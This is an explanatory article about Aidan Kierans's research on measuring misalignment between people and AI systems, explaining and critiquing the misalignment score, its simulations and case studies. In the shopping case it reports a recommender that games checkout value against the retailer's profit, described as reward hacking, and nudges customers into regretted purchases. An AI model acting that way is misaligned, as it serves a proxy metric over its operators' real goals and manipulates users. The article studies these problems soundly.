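# Aidan Kierans on measuring misalignment among people and AI systems

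## Aidan Kierans and the question of whom an AI is aligned with

Aidan Kierans is a doctoral student in computer science and engineering at the University of Connecticut who works on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Kierans is the lead author of a paper that treats alignment as a relation between particular agents on particular matters. In the paper, an agent is a person or an AI system that holds goals. The co-authors are Avijit Ghosh, Hananel Hazan and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who is Kierans's doctoral supervisor. A later paper concerns legal liability for catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI systems.

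Kierans earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and philosophy at the same time. In an undated statement on the *Aidan Kierans* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Kierans wrote that AI poses "non-negligible and unacceptable existential and catastrophic risks" and named honesty in AI systems as a research interest.

Kierans's personal web page, whose newest dated entries are from about mid-2025, lists the rest of Kierans's career. In summer 2023 Kierans was a policy fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, and built a database for tracking AI policy. In summer 2024 Kierans led weekly strategy sessions at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Kierans founded the student group Beneficial and Ethical AI at UConn (BEACON) in February 2024 and ran it until May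 2025. Since January 2024 Kierans has done red-teaming for OpenAI, which means attacking systems on purpose to find their faults. These systems included an early version of Operator, an agent that uses a computer on its user's behalf. On July 1, 2025 Kierans announced an online workshop on machine ethics for philosophers and computer scientists.

A search found no link between Kierans and ERA, a Cambridge fellowship programme in AI safety. Kierans's page has no ERA entry, and the name does not appear in ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* or *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. It is also missing from *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)*, Aldred's (2022) list of the 2022 talks, which dates from when the programme had its earlier name. The search did not find full lists for 2023 and 2024, but when ERA ran in those summers, Kierans was at the Center for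 Democracy and Technology in 2023 and at MATS in 2024.

### The alignment problem

Nobody can write down everything they want from an AI system, so designers give it a simpler target, and the system may meet that target without doing what they wanted. TechTarget's *AI alignment* distinguishes three kinds of goal that can differ: the intended goal, which is what the human operator wants; the specified goal, which the designers write into the system's objective or its training data; and the emergent goal, which the system actually advances.

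For example, a video company might intend to offer something people are glad to use, but specify minutes watched as the goal because it can count minutes. The two goals differ, since people also watch things they regret. The trained system may then depart from the specified goal as well. It may learn to favour angry videos because anger went with long viewing in the training data, and continue to favour them even after viewers tire of them and switch off.

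Working out what people want by watching their behaviour is also hard. A December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine listed some reasons: people are often irrational, they act against their own values, and their values change over a lifetime and between generations.

All of this describes a gap between one system and one source of goals. The source is often "the user", "the operator" or "humanity", and much work is done as if the choice among them mattered little. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) object to this in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. They write that most earlier work defines misalignment as a global property of an AI system, often one that the system either has or lacks. They ask with whom an agent is aligned, and on what.

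### The argument for a relative notion

In *Getting AIs working toward human goals*, a 2025 article for the news site The Conversation, Kierans starts from ordinary human disagreement, with the example of a self-driving car about to have an accident. A pedestrian might want the car to brake hard, while a passenger might prefer it to swerve. Whatever the car does will suit one of them better. Aligning it with "human values" doesn't settle what it should do, because the people involved want different things.

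If the car is to follow what people want on the whole, it needs a rule for combining their wishes, and the choice of rule matters. The most natural rule is to follow the majority, but the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can be inconsistent. Suppose three people rank three options. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority preference runs in a circle, so "what the group wants" is undefined until somebody picks a further rule to break the circle. Most groups are less awkward than this one, but the example shows that a group can lack a clear preference even when all its members have one.

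An AI system can also serve one party at another's expense. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that the AI in social media is already misaligned with humanity, for instance because it spreads disinformation. In the first version of their paper, from June 2024, Kierans and colleagues used Facebook to show why that claim is incomplete. Facebook's AI may suit the company's shareholders and foreign propagandists who want an audience, while it harms the people who use the site. Calling the system "misaligned" without saying with whom omits the most useful part of the description.

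The Facebook example shows misalignment with users only if they have goals that the system frustrates, such as not being misled. They very probably do, but that claim needs evidence. In the paper, alignment depends on whether goals are compatible, and Kierans and colleagues say that their model does not address whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly for that agent. Harming users is therefore not enough to make a system misaligned with them. Someone who wants to scroll until three in the morning is aligned on that matter with a feed built to keep people scrolling, even if the habit is bad for them.

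Finally, two agents can agree on one matter and clash on another. Facebook may serve a user well when it shows news of old friends and badly when it shows a false story about a vaccine. A single judgment of the pair would have to average the two matters or ignore one of them. Kierans and colleagues call such pairs "strange bedfellows", and they account for them by dividing life into problem areas, which are matters on which agents may hold goals.

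"This AI is aligned" is incomplete in the same way as "this town is near", because it doesn't say whom the AI is aligned with or on what matter. The paper also computes a misalignment score for a whole population, which is essentially the average conflict between two agents picked at random. Someone could accept the argument that alignment is relative and still reject this way of calculating it.

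### Interests that nearly everyone shares

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that might kill or disempower everyone, and has little to do with pedestrians and passengers. Almost all people want to go on living, so "aligned with humanity" seems to have a clear meaning here, and talk of stakeholders (anyone whose interests a system affects) can look like a distraction.

People who agree on an end often disagree about the means. The pedestrian and the passenger each want to survive, so they want the car to do different things. Governments that all want to avoid a catastrophe may still disagree about how much risk to take and who should bear it.

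This does not fully answer the objection, because some outcomes are bad for practically everyone no matter what means are chosen. A relative notion of alignment has to be able to represent those outcomes, and it can. An AI whose goal rules out human survival conflicts with every person on that matter, so "misaligned with humanity" is shorthand for saying that the AI is misaligned with each person on it.

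The population score works much worse in this case. Suppose 99 people all want to live, one AI has a goal that excludes it, and everyone cares as much as possible. Only 99 of the group's 4,950 pairs of agents, those that include the AI, are in conflict, so the average is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks like near-perfect harmony. With a million agents it would be 0.000002. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out power relations between agents. They mention the option of scaling up some parts of the population but advise against it, because they see the model's practical value in aligning AI more fairly. Counting each agent equally is a sensible way to keep a powerful minority from dominating the score, but it also means that one agent able to harm all the others barely affects it. The average hides the relation between the AI and each person, which is what matters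 for catastrophic risk, one of the applications listed in the paper.

### Definitions that already name a party

Readers who know the field may feel that Kierans is arguing for something already accepted, since some existing definitions of alignment include the party an AI is aligned with. In TechTarget's definition, the intended goals are those of "the human operator". The entry *AI alignment* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes alignment as steering AI toward the goals of a person or group. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more exact definition in 2018, in which calling an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, means that "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

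The objection is fair about the history, since at least one well-known line of work never treated alignment as a property of a system alone. But Christiano's definition stipulates that an AI is aligned with its operator, which leaves out everyone else. An AI that does just what a propagandist asks is aligned in this sense, even though it deceives other people. Christiano could reply that he left them out deliberately, because getting an AI to try to do what anyone wants is a hard technical problem worth isolating. Kierans and colleagues instead want to describe a whole setting, in which an AI's alignment "might be with an adversary" of the people who built or own it.

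The two notions also differ because Christiano's concerns what the AI is trying to do, while Kierans's concerns whether goals can be satisfied together. In Kierans's basic model, an agent with no goal on a matter conflicts with nobody, so a machine that does nothing counts as aligned with everyone, although no operator would say that it was trying to help. A low misalignment score therefore does not show that anybody is getting what they want from the AI.

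Giving every person a loyal AI of their own would keep the operator-based definition and leave nobody out, but the group as a whole might still do badly.

AI agents can each be aligned with their own user and still leave every user worse off. Suppose ten people share a fishery, each with an agent acting for them. Each extra catch gives its owner 1 unit of benefit but depletes the stock, causing a loss of 2 units spread evenly across the group. An agent that acts only for its own user takes the fish, because that user gains 1 and loses only 0.2. When all ten agents do this, each user gains 1 but loses 2, and ends up worse off than if nobody had taken the extra catch.

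Agents that are each aligned with an individual may therefore not be aligned with the group as a whole. The fishery example does not show how often this happens in practice, because it is invented and involves a shared resource, where one would most expect such conflicts. People who use their agents to draft letters, by contrast, are not depleting a common stock. The example also does not show that one agent for everybody would be better overall, since whoever sets up that agent must decide how to trade one user's wishes against another's.

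### Measuring a conflict and settling it

The relative notion helps least with that decision, because knowing that shareholders and users want incompatible things from Facebook's AI does not settle who should get their way. The philosopher Iason Gabriel treated this as the central difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel thought theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than wait for agreement on the true morality.

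Kierans and colleagues credit Gabriel with raising the problem of plural values. They reply, in effect, that they are doing a different job, which is measuring misalignment between AI agents and different cultures, and that methods for this remain underdeveloped. The reply is reasonable, because people who want fair terms need to know where they disagree and how much each side cares, and a measure could show this.

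Treating a lower score as the aim causes problems. If 100 people are split evenly between two mutually exclusive goals, slightly over half of all pairs conflict, and the score is about 0.51. If 40 people from one side join the other, the score falls to 0.18. It falls by the same amount whichever side they leave, and whether good arguments or a propaganda campaign persuaded them. In the Facebook case, a system that persuaded its users to stop minding disinformation would lower the score.

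Kierans concedes in the Conversation article that goals and preferences sometimes "don't fully reflect what humans want", and says that work is under way on aligning AI to experts in moral philosophy. That work could draw on formal systems for reasoning about duties and about what people ought to endorse. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have already developed such systems, and the main remaining task is to combine them with the standard mathematics of probability and decision.

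Turning to experts is in slight tension with the earlier paper, which quotes with approval a 2023 statement by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson that no group of experts should decide unilaterally "to which values safe AI should be aligned". The statement objects only to unilateral decisions, so philosophers could still act as advisers if the public could inspect and reject their reasoning. But an AI that simply adopted their conclusions would be aligned with a small group that excludes most people.

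Kierans's doctoral research is on automating moral reasoning for AI systems. The titles of two single-author papers, *Benchmarked Ethics: A Roadmap to AI Alignment, Moral Knowledge, and Control* (2023) and *ReNorM: Aligning AI Requires Automating Reasoning Norms*, suggest a similar focus. Kierans submitted the second to the position-paper track of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

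## How the misalignment score is calculated

The misalignment score adapts contention, an older measure of public controversy that Kierans's supervisor developed with two colleagues (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017, *Is Climate Change Controversial?*). Contention is the chance that two people picked at random from a population have conflicting stances on a topic.

How contentious an issue is depends on the population. In Pew Research Center polls, 98% of the scientists surveyed agreed that humans have evolved, while 31% of US adults thought humans had always existed in their present form.

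People with no stance do not conflict with anyone, so including them can change the result a lot. For the 2016 US presidential election, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues calculated a contention of 0.89 among those who voted, but only 0.31 when they included the estimated 41.1% of eligible voters who did not vote. It dropped because two people can conflict only if both voted, which is true of about 35% of pairs (0.589 × 0.589).

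*Modeling Controversy within Populations*, a conference paper by Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan from the same year, added a second quantity, importance, which is the share of the population that a topic affects. Kierans and colleagues started from this version. They turned stances into goals and topics into problem areas, and added AI systems to the population. They also list varying levels of conflict among their extensions, but Jang and colleagues' formula already included a probability of conflict between two stances. The larger change is that importance is now defined for each agent, so two agents can care about the same matter to different degrees.

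### The inputs

To calculate a score, someone has to supply:

- a population of n agents, who may be people, AI systems or both;
- a list of problem areas, each of interest to at least one agent;
- one goal for each agent in each area, or the null goal if the agent has none there;
- a conflict value for each pair of goals, from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive);
- a weight for each agent in each area, from 0 (doesn't care) to 1 (cares as much as possible).

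The conflict value is 0 whenever two agents hold the same goal or one of them holds the null goal. If Ann and Ben both want the last loaf of bread, the modeller has to write their goals as "Ann gets the loaf" and "Ben gets the loaf", because writing both as "get the loaf" would make the conflict value 0.

Kierans and colleagues define the conflict value as the probability that two goals are incompatible, but they also describe it as a degree of conflict. A value of 0.5 could therefore mean either that the goals have a 50% chance of conflicting completely or that they are certain to conflict partially. The calculation treats both cases the same way, though they may call for different responses.

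### One problem area

The score for one area is the average conflict value over all pairs of different agents:

score = (sum of conflict values over all ordered pairs) / n(n − 1)

Suppose nine office workers and an AI scheduling assistant have to choose one day for a weekly meeting. Six of the workers want Monday and three want Friday. The assistant's settings also give it the goal of Friday. The misalignment score is the share of ordered pairs of agents whose goals conflict. Ten agents make 90 ordered pairs, and 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 of these conflict, so the score is 48/90, or about 0.53.

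When all the goals in an area are mutually exclusive, it is enough to know how many agents hold each one. If n₁ agents hold the first goal, n₂ the second and so on, then:

score = 2 × (n₁n₂ + n₁n₃ + n₂n₃ + …) / n(n − 1)

This sum must leave out agents with the null goal, because the paper says that goal conflicts with nothing, but those agents still count towards n. The version in the conference proceedings leaves them out, but the preprint that contains the appendices sums over all goals, including the null goal. If ten more colleagues don't mind when the meeting is, the score should fall to 48/380, or 0.13. Treating "don't mind" as a goal that conflicts with Monday and Friday would instead raise it to 0.65.

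### Weights and several areas

To include how much agents care, Kierans and colleagues multiply each pair's conflict value by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, which is the square root of their product. They then take a plain average over the m problem areas:

overall score = (1/m) × sum over areas of [sum of c × √(w₁w₂) over all ordered pairs / n(n − 1)]

Here c is the pair's conflict value, and w₁ and w₂ are the two agents' weights in that area. Suppose the six who want Monday have weight 1 and the four on the Friday side have weight 0.25. Each clashing pair now counts for √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, so the score falls from 0.53 to 0.27. If we add a second area on which all ten agree, such as keeping the meeting under an hour, the overall score halves again to 0.13.

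The paper still writes the weighted result as a probability, but it is better to think of it as an average, because no event in the office has a probability of 0.27.

A matter that one side cares about intensely and the other barely notices adds little to the score, because the geometric mean of two weights is low when either is very small. Weights of 1 and 0.01, for example, have a geometric mean of 0.1 and an ordinary average of about 0.5. Kierans and colleagues prefer the geometric mean partly because they consider it less sensitive to extreme values than the ordinary average. It is less sensitive to very large values but more sensitive to very small ones, and weights can't exceed 1.

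### The supposed upper bound

Suppose a very large population of agents is split evenly among k mutually exclusive goals. Each agent shares its goal with about 1/k of the others, so two randomly chosen agents have conflicting goals with probability (k − 1)/k. This is 0.5 for two goals, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five.

The score is higher in a small population because an agent can't be paired with itself, which leaves it one fewer agreeing partner. Theorem 3 in the paper's appendix gives the exact value for n agents split evenly over k goals as n(k − 1)/(k(n − 1)). The score is 5/9, or 0.56, for ten agents split evenly over two goals, and 1 for two agents with opposed goals.

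Theorem 4 then gives (k − 1)/k as an exclusive upper bound, meaning the score always stays below it. Theorem 3 contradicts this, because it gives a score of (k − 1)/k multiplied by n/(n − 1). The factor n/(n − 1) is always greater than 1, so the score approaches (k − 1)/k from above as the population grows. Even the uneven split in the office, at 0.53, exceeds the supposed bound of 0.5.

The mistake may be left over from the first version of the paper, which divided by n² as the contention model does. That formula lets the same agent be picked twice, and since no agent conflicts with itself, the score can't exceed (k − 1)/k. The error is trivial for a thousand agents (0.5005 instead of 0.5), but it matters for populations of two or three, such as the three agents in the paper's shopping case.

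### The five simulations

Kierans and colleagues ran five simulations to see how the score behaves. In each, a program created agents, gave them goals and calculated the score, excluding null goals.

The first two simulations used up to 100 agents with random goals, set all weights and conflict values to 1, and had 100 runs for each point. With three goals per area, the score settled at the same level whether there were one, two or five areas. With four areas and k goals in each, where k ranged from two to five, the score settled near (k − 1)/k, so more goals meant a higher score.

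According to the paper, the first result suggests that misalignment becomes more predictable as a population grows. This follows from assigning goals at random. Two agents with random goals clash with probability (k − 1)/k in a population of any size, so adding agents reduces noise without changing the expected score. Real people don't get their goals at random, so a growing population might split or converge instead.

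The third simulation varied the weight of the agents who held one goal in one area. The text gives the number of agents as 1,000, but the figure's caption gives 100. Setting that weight to 0 removed all misalignment in the area when there were two goals, but only about half when there were four, because the other three groups still conflicted with each other. The geometric mean also makes the score rise quickly at first as the weight increases from 0, so with two goals a weight of 0.25 produces half of the full score.

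For the fourth, they divided 1,000 agents among two to five goals and varied the share that held the first goal. Misalignment was highest when the groups were equal in size and fell to zero when everyone held the same goal.

The last simulation gave 120 agents random weights between 0.25 and 0.75 and varied the level of conflict in each area. Worlds with the same average conflict had about the same score. For example, a world with one area of conflict at 0.5 scored about the same as a world with three areas at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

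All of these results follow from the formulas. They are a useful check that the code matches the algebra, but they contain no data on real people or AI systems, so they can't show that the score measures anything outside the model. Jang and colleagues tested the contention model in a way that it could have failed. They used it to rank Wikipedia articles and compared the ranking with existing judgments of which articles were controversial. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, contention multiplied by importance scored 0.660, slightly better than an existing method's 0.649.

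### Older measures of the same kind

Ecologists have long used a very similar formula. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two animals picked at random from a habitat belong to different species. When goals are mutually exclusive and every agent has one, the misalignment score is this index with a correction for small populations. Rao's quadratic entropy, which the statistician C. R. Rao introduced in 1982, also accounts for how different the species are. Replacing the distance between species with the conflict value between goals gives the score for one area, apart from the same correction.

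The first version of the paper noted that the score resembles entropy in information theory, and wrongly stated in a footnote that the two would be identical if every agent had to hold a goal. Shannon's entropy uses logarithms and is 0.97 bits for a 6–4 split, while the Gini–Simpson index is 0.48.

Unlike the misalignment score, measures of polarization are highest when a population forms two large camps. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed one in 1994 that gives extra weight to the size of a person's own group. In a simple version, two equal camps score 0.25 and five equal camps score 0.16, while the misalignment score rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A country on the edge of civil war could therefore have a lower misalignment score than one with a dozen rival parties. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. A plan that suits everybody may be harder to find with a dozen parties,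 but polarization is probably the better measure for someone worried about violence.

### Indifference and unimportant matters

Counting indifference as alignment is awkward for AI, because a common worry is that AI systems will harm people out of indifference. Suppose an AI that runs a factory has no goal for the river beside it, and pollutes the river because that is cheap. The AI would still count as perfectly aligned with the people who drink the water in the area "clean river".

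A modeller can fix this by giving the AI the goal "discharge waste cheaply" in that area. Kierans and colleagues note in the first version that the null goal could instead conflict with every other goal, but this would make harmless bystanders look like opponents. The model can therefore represent the polluted river only if the modeller has already noticed the side effect.

Averaging over areas also lets agreement on trivial matters dilute a serious conflict. Kierans and colleagues argue that areas should count equally in the average because the agents' weights already express importance. But an area that nobody cares about adds 0 to the sum and 1 to the number of areas, so it lowers the score just as much as an area that people care about and agree on. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of areas would prevent this. The office would then score 0.42 on the meeting day, and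 adding an area that nobody cares about would not change that score. The drawback is that the score would also stay the same if everyone cared half as much.

The score also depends on how we divide issues into problem areas. If we split the office's points of agreement into length, room and agenda, the overall score falls from 0.13 to 0.07, though nobody has changed their mind. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that problem areas are still hard to define precisely, particularly when they depend on each other. They also suggest that policymakers could require new frontier models to reach certain alignment scores, but a developer with a say in the list of areas could meet that requirement by adding areas where agreement is easy.

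Even with a fixed list of areas, the score can leave out who disagrees with whom. Suppose the office splits 6 to 4 on two matters. The score is the same whether the same four agents lose both times or a different four lose each time, though a permanent minority has much more reason to complain. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes a related problem in language models adapted to imitate demographic groups. Such a model may match a group's support for each of two policies but fail to reproduce the tendency of people who favour one to oppose the other.

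### Who counts

The score combines conflict among people with conflict between people and AI. In the office, 24 pairs clash if we count each pair once, and 18 of them consist of two people, so three quarters of the conflicts would remain if the assistant broke down. Kierans and colleagues include conflicts among people on purpose, since they think that solving AI alignment requires first dealing with the difficulty of aligning humans. This is a good reason to measure both kinds of conflict, but not to report only the total. The people alone score 0.50, and the pairs of one person and the assistant score 0.67. These separate scores are more informative than the combined score of 0.53.

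Dori-Hacohen and colleagues had already listed equal counting as a limitation of contention, because influential people can spread their stances further than others. AI systems add another difficulty because they are easy to copy. If the office runs 90 more copies of its assistant, all set to Friday, the score falls from 0.53 to 0.11, even though the nine people disagree as much as before. Equal counting protects people from a powerful minority only if someone first decides whether copies of one model count as one agent or many.

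The score describes a population at a single moment, but copies can also influence each other. In the experiments in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents running on the same language model interacted and could change their opinions. For some models and topics, a group that would settle on one opinion if it started evenly split could end up supporting the opposite one under other starting conditions.

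### Measuring alignment from survey data

This calculation assumes that the agents' goals are already known. Kierans and colleagues leave open how to learn them, though they point to progress by other researchers. One way to start is to ask people and AI systems the same questions. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) did this in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, using European Social Survey answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten language models 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer to each question.

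For each person, model and question, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1. They then averaged over the questions that all the models had answered, and over the people in each group. Subtracting this score from 1 gives a measure close to Kierans's formula with each question as a problem area and every weight set to 1. The main difference is that their score compares people only with models, so disagreement among people isn't counted and adding copies of a model doesn't change the score.

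Average alignment ranged from 0.581 to 0.745 depending on the model. Across the ten models, Swedes were the best aligned and Bulgarians the worst, about 0.09 apart. People who felt comfortable on their household income were about 0.04 better aligned than those who were struggling. Measuring alignment relative to particular groups revealed these modest gaps, which a single figure for "humanity" would have hidden.

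The two models with the highest scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the middle of the scale. On a five-point scale, the middle answer is never more than two steps from anybody's, so it scores at least 0.6. Noncommittal answers therefore score well, much as indifference does in Kierans's model. Wightman and colleagues checked for this and found that people's tendency to give extreme answers did not explain their main results, though it could account for part of the pattern.

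The choice of questions also affected the results. On the full set of questions that all the models answered, a person's country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in alignment, depending on the model. On a narrower set of 21 questions about personal values, country explained much less of the variation for most models. Neither set is the correct one, so anyone who reports such a score should say which questions were used.

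The survey method does not measure how much each person cares about a question. This information can be collected. The voting-advice website iSideWith asked its users to rate the importance of political issues, and Dori-Hacohen and colleagues used the averages. Information about goals is harder to collect. Two people who both say that being rich matters to them give matching answers, but they may be competing for the same job. A language model's answer to a question about its values is also weak evidence of what it will pursue when it acts for someone.

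## The case studies, and the paper's publication and reception

The paper took three years to reach its final form. Dori-Hacohen first presented the idea on February 28, 2022 at SafeAI, a workshop at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. In the slides for that talk, Kierans and colleagues used two examples. One was a shopping app, which also appears in the final paper. The other was a set of disinformation bots, which were aligned with the Russian operators who ran them and misaligned with most users in the United States and Ukraine. The slides listed work with real data sets as a next step.

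Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen wrote a short paper for the ML Safety Workshop at the NeurIPS conference later in 2022. In the abstract, they left "more thorough verification for future work". In July 2023, they took the paper to a second workshop, at a logic-programming conference (ICLP) in London. Their text for that workshop was still pure theory. It scored one problem area at a time and had no weights or worked cases.

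Ghosh joined for the version that the group posted on the preprint server arXiv in June 2024 and revised that September. They presented a poster at AAAI in Philadelphia on February 28, 2025, three years after the first talk. The paper appeared in the alignment track of the conference proceedings that April, and the group last revised the preprint on June 1, 2025.

The June 2024 version has a case about social media moderation that the AAAI paper leaves out. The AAAI paper's two cases are shopping and an autonomous vehicle.

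### Moderating a forum

In the moderation case, an AI system moderates an online forum used by an American and an Italian. The problem areas are gun control, immigration and participation in the forum. The moderator learned from data that mostly reflect American politics, so it classifies opinions as extreme by American standards. When the Italian posts a view that is moderate in Italy but unusual in the United States, the moderator blocks it. The moderator therefore conflicts with the Italian over participation, while the American can go on posting.

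A developer who tested this moderator only on Americans might not notice anything wrong. Kierans and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale in an appendix to the preprint. They write that attempts to align general-purpose models with a vague notion of "humanity" have in practice aligned them mainly with Western culture.

Treating Americans as one group is also too coarse. In the 2023 workshop paper, Kierans and colleagues point out that Americans on the right would call Facebook's AI misaligned for suppressing free speech, while those on the left would call it misaligned for amplifying disinformation. Loosening the moderation would please the first group and annoy the second.

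Kierans and colleagues did not compute a score for this case. The result would depend heavily on how the modeller describes the moderator, and two different descriptions seem defensible. Suppose every weight is 1, the two users clash completely over guns and immigration, and the moderator clashes with the Italian over participation. Under the first description, the moderator has no goal concerning guns or immigration, so one of the three pairs conflicts in each area, and the overall score is 0.33. Under the second, the moderator favours the American's position on both subjects, so two of the three pairs conflict in those areas, and the score rises to 0.56.

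Neither number would reveal who gets blocked. A moderator that learned from Italian data and silenced the American would produce exactly the same scores.

### Shopping for groceries and for clearance goods

The shopping case involves a customer, a large retailer and the retailer's AI recommender system. The customer uses an app to order groceries for pickup, and the recommender saves them time by suggesting familiar items and combinations for meals. Late one night, the recommender leads the customer to buy holiday items on clearance. The customer feels guilty and returns them for a refund.

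Kierans and colleagues gave the three agents these goals, weights and conflict values:

| | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's goal (weight) | Convenience at a low price (0.8) | Avoid impulse buying (0.6) |
| Retailer's goal (weight) | Increase net profits (0.9) | Move inventory (0.7) |
| Recommender's goal (weight) | Maximize checkout value (1.0) | Maximize checkout value (1.0) |
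| Conflict, customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Conflict, customer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Conflict, retailer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each pair contributes its conflict value multiplied by the geometric mean of the two weights. For groceries:

- customer and retailer: 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.085
- customer and recommender: 0.1 × √(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.089
- retailer and recommender: 0.1 × √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.095

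The average is 0.09. For household goods:

- customer and retailer: 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.324
- customer and recommender: 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.697
- retailer and recommender: 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.251

This average is 0.42, and the mean of the two areas is 0.26. The preprint's formula for this case would instead give 0.06, 0.28 and 0.17, because it divides by the square of the number of agents, n. The reported scores use the main model's divisor, n(n − 1).

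Kierans and colleagues say the scores match their intuition that the three agents are much more aligned on groceries. But they chose the weights and conflict values themselves, and they set every grocery conflict to 0.1. A different intuition would have led to different inputs, so the case shows how to use the formula but can't show that it is right. The conflict value of 0.9 between customer and recommender matters most. If it were 0.5, the household score would be 0.32.

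The conflict between the retailer and its own recommender is easy to overlook. Suppose a decoration sells for $40. The retailer makes $10 if the customer keeps it and loses $12 on shipping and handling if the customer returns it. If half the buyers return it, the retailer loses an average of $1 per sale, but a recommender that maximizes checkout value is scored on the full $40 every time. Kierans and colleagues call this subtle reward hacking, in which a system raises the number it is scored on without achieving the goal that number was meant to measure.

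In the 2022 slides, Kierans and colleagues suggested that a better recommender would predict which items would be refunded and not recommend them. This would help the retailer and spare customers some bad purchases. It would not prevent purchases that customers regret but keep, because those still make money. If the recommender adopted the retailer's goal and kept its own weight of 1, its conflict with the retailer would drop to 0 and its conflict with the customer to 0.5. The household score would then be 0.24, all of it from conflict with the customer.

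Kierans presents the shopping example a little differently in an article for The Conversation, which the South African technology site Stuff republished. In this version, a recommender that leads someone to make an unnecessary purchase can be aligned with the retailer's goal of increasing sales, and only the customer loses. Either version is possible, depending on whether the retailer's goal is sales or the profit left after returns, so a modeller has to state the goal precisely before choosing a conflict value.

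A footnote in the paper correctly says that it is easy to add more agents of any kind and recalculate, but the result depends on how the modeller counts software, as it did with the copied office assistants. With 1,000 identical customers, one retailer and one recommender, the household score falls from 0.42 to 0.002. If we instead count a separate copy of the recommender for each customer, and let every copy conflict with every customer, the score is 0.35.

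### A pedestrian and a self-driving car

The vehicle case comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator whose developers run a competition for self-driving software. In the competition's scenario 17, a pedestrian appears unexpectedly in front of an autonomous vehicle, which must make an emergency manoeuvre. The agents are the vehicle and the pedestrian, and the problem areas are eight kinds of event that the competition penalizes.

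The vehicle's weights are the fractions of a competitor's score that those penalties take away. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, so its weight is 0.50. Running a stop sign multiplies the score by 0.80, so its weight is 0.20. Kierans and colleagues estimated the pedestrian's weights themselves.

Taking the vehicle's weights from competition penalties at least gives them a source outside the paper. But the penalties exist to rank driving software, and they are a doubtful guide to how much weight a vehicle should give each event. A competitor that runs two red lights keeps 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its score, slightly less than if it had hit a pedestrian.

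In the June 2024 version, the vehicle and the pedestrian had the same goal in every area, to avoid the event. Kierans and colleagues therefore dropped the conflict term, averaged the weights and reported a misalignment of 0.254. By their own definition, two agents with the same goal have a conflict value of 0, so the score should have been 0. The 0.254 instead measured how much the two agents cared about avoiding accidents. If both had cared more about preventing the same collision, their misalignment score would have been higher.

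The later version restores the conflict term. Kierans and colleagues now assume that the two agents may disagree about how to avoid an accident, even though both want to avoid it. This is a reasonable repair, provided that we read the goals as different ones, such as "avoid the collision by braking" and "avoid it by swerving". The weights are as follows, and the last column gives each area's score for one vehicle and one pedestrian in full conflict:

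| Event to avoid | Vehicle's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian collision | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Vehicle collision | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Red light violation | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Stop sign violation | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Route blockage | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Inappropriate speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
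| Yield violation | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The average over the eight areas is 0.21. Kierans and colleagues then simulated 1,000 agents and varied the share that were vehicles. The score is highest at an even split, where about half of all pairs consist of a vehicle and a pedestrian. The other pairs share a goal and add nothing, so the score is about 0.11. If the conflict value is 0.5 instead of 1, the score is about 0.05.

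Kierans and colleagues attribute these low scores to the many areas with low weights. To check this, they set all the weights to 1, which raises the peak to about 0.50. The explanation is correct, but averaging over areas also lowers the scores, because the collision counts for only one eighth of the total, the same as stop signs. The simulation also gives every area the same conflict value, though it is hard to see what the vehicle and the pedestrian would disagree about at a stop sign.

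Another problem is that the simulation of 1,000 agents counts conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians who may never meet, whereas the emergency involves only one of each. For a safety engineer, the 0.70 for that pair is much more useful than the 0.11, although both figures depend on the assumption of full conflict.

This case leaves out the passenger from Kierans's article in The Conversation. If we add a passenger who sides with the vehicle and cares about the collision as much as the pedestrian does, the misalignment score in that area falls from 0.70 to 0.56, because the passenger and the vehicle agree. The group counts as better aligned even though the pedestrian now has two opponents instead of one.

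### Awards, press and citations

The work won two workshop prizes. UConn announced in March 2023 that the paper had received the AI Risk Analysis Award at the NeurIPS workshop. Kierans and Dori-Hacohen also won best poster at the London workshop in July 2023, according to UConn's *CSE Ph.D. Student Aidan Kierans Wins Best Poster Award*. Both prizes came before the version with weights and case studies, so they are evidence of reviewers' support for the basic idea only.

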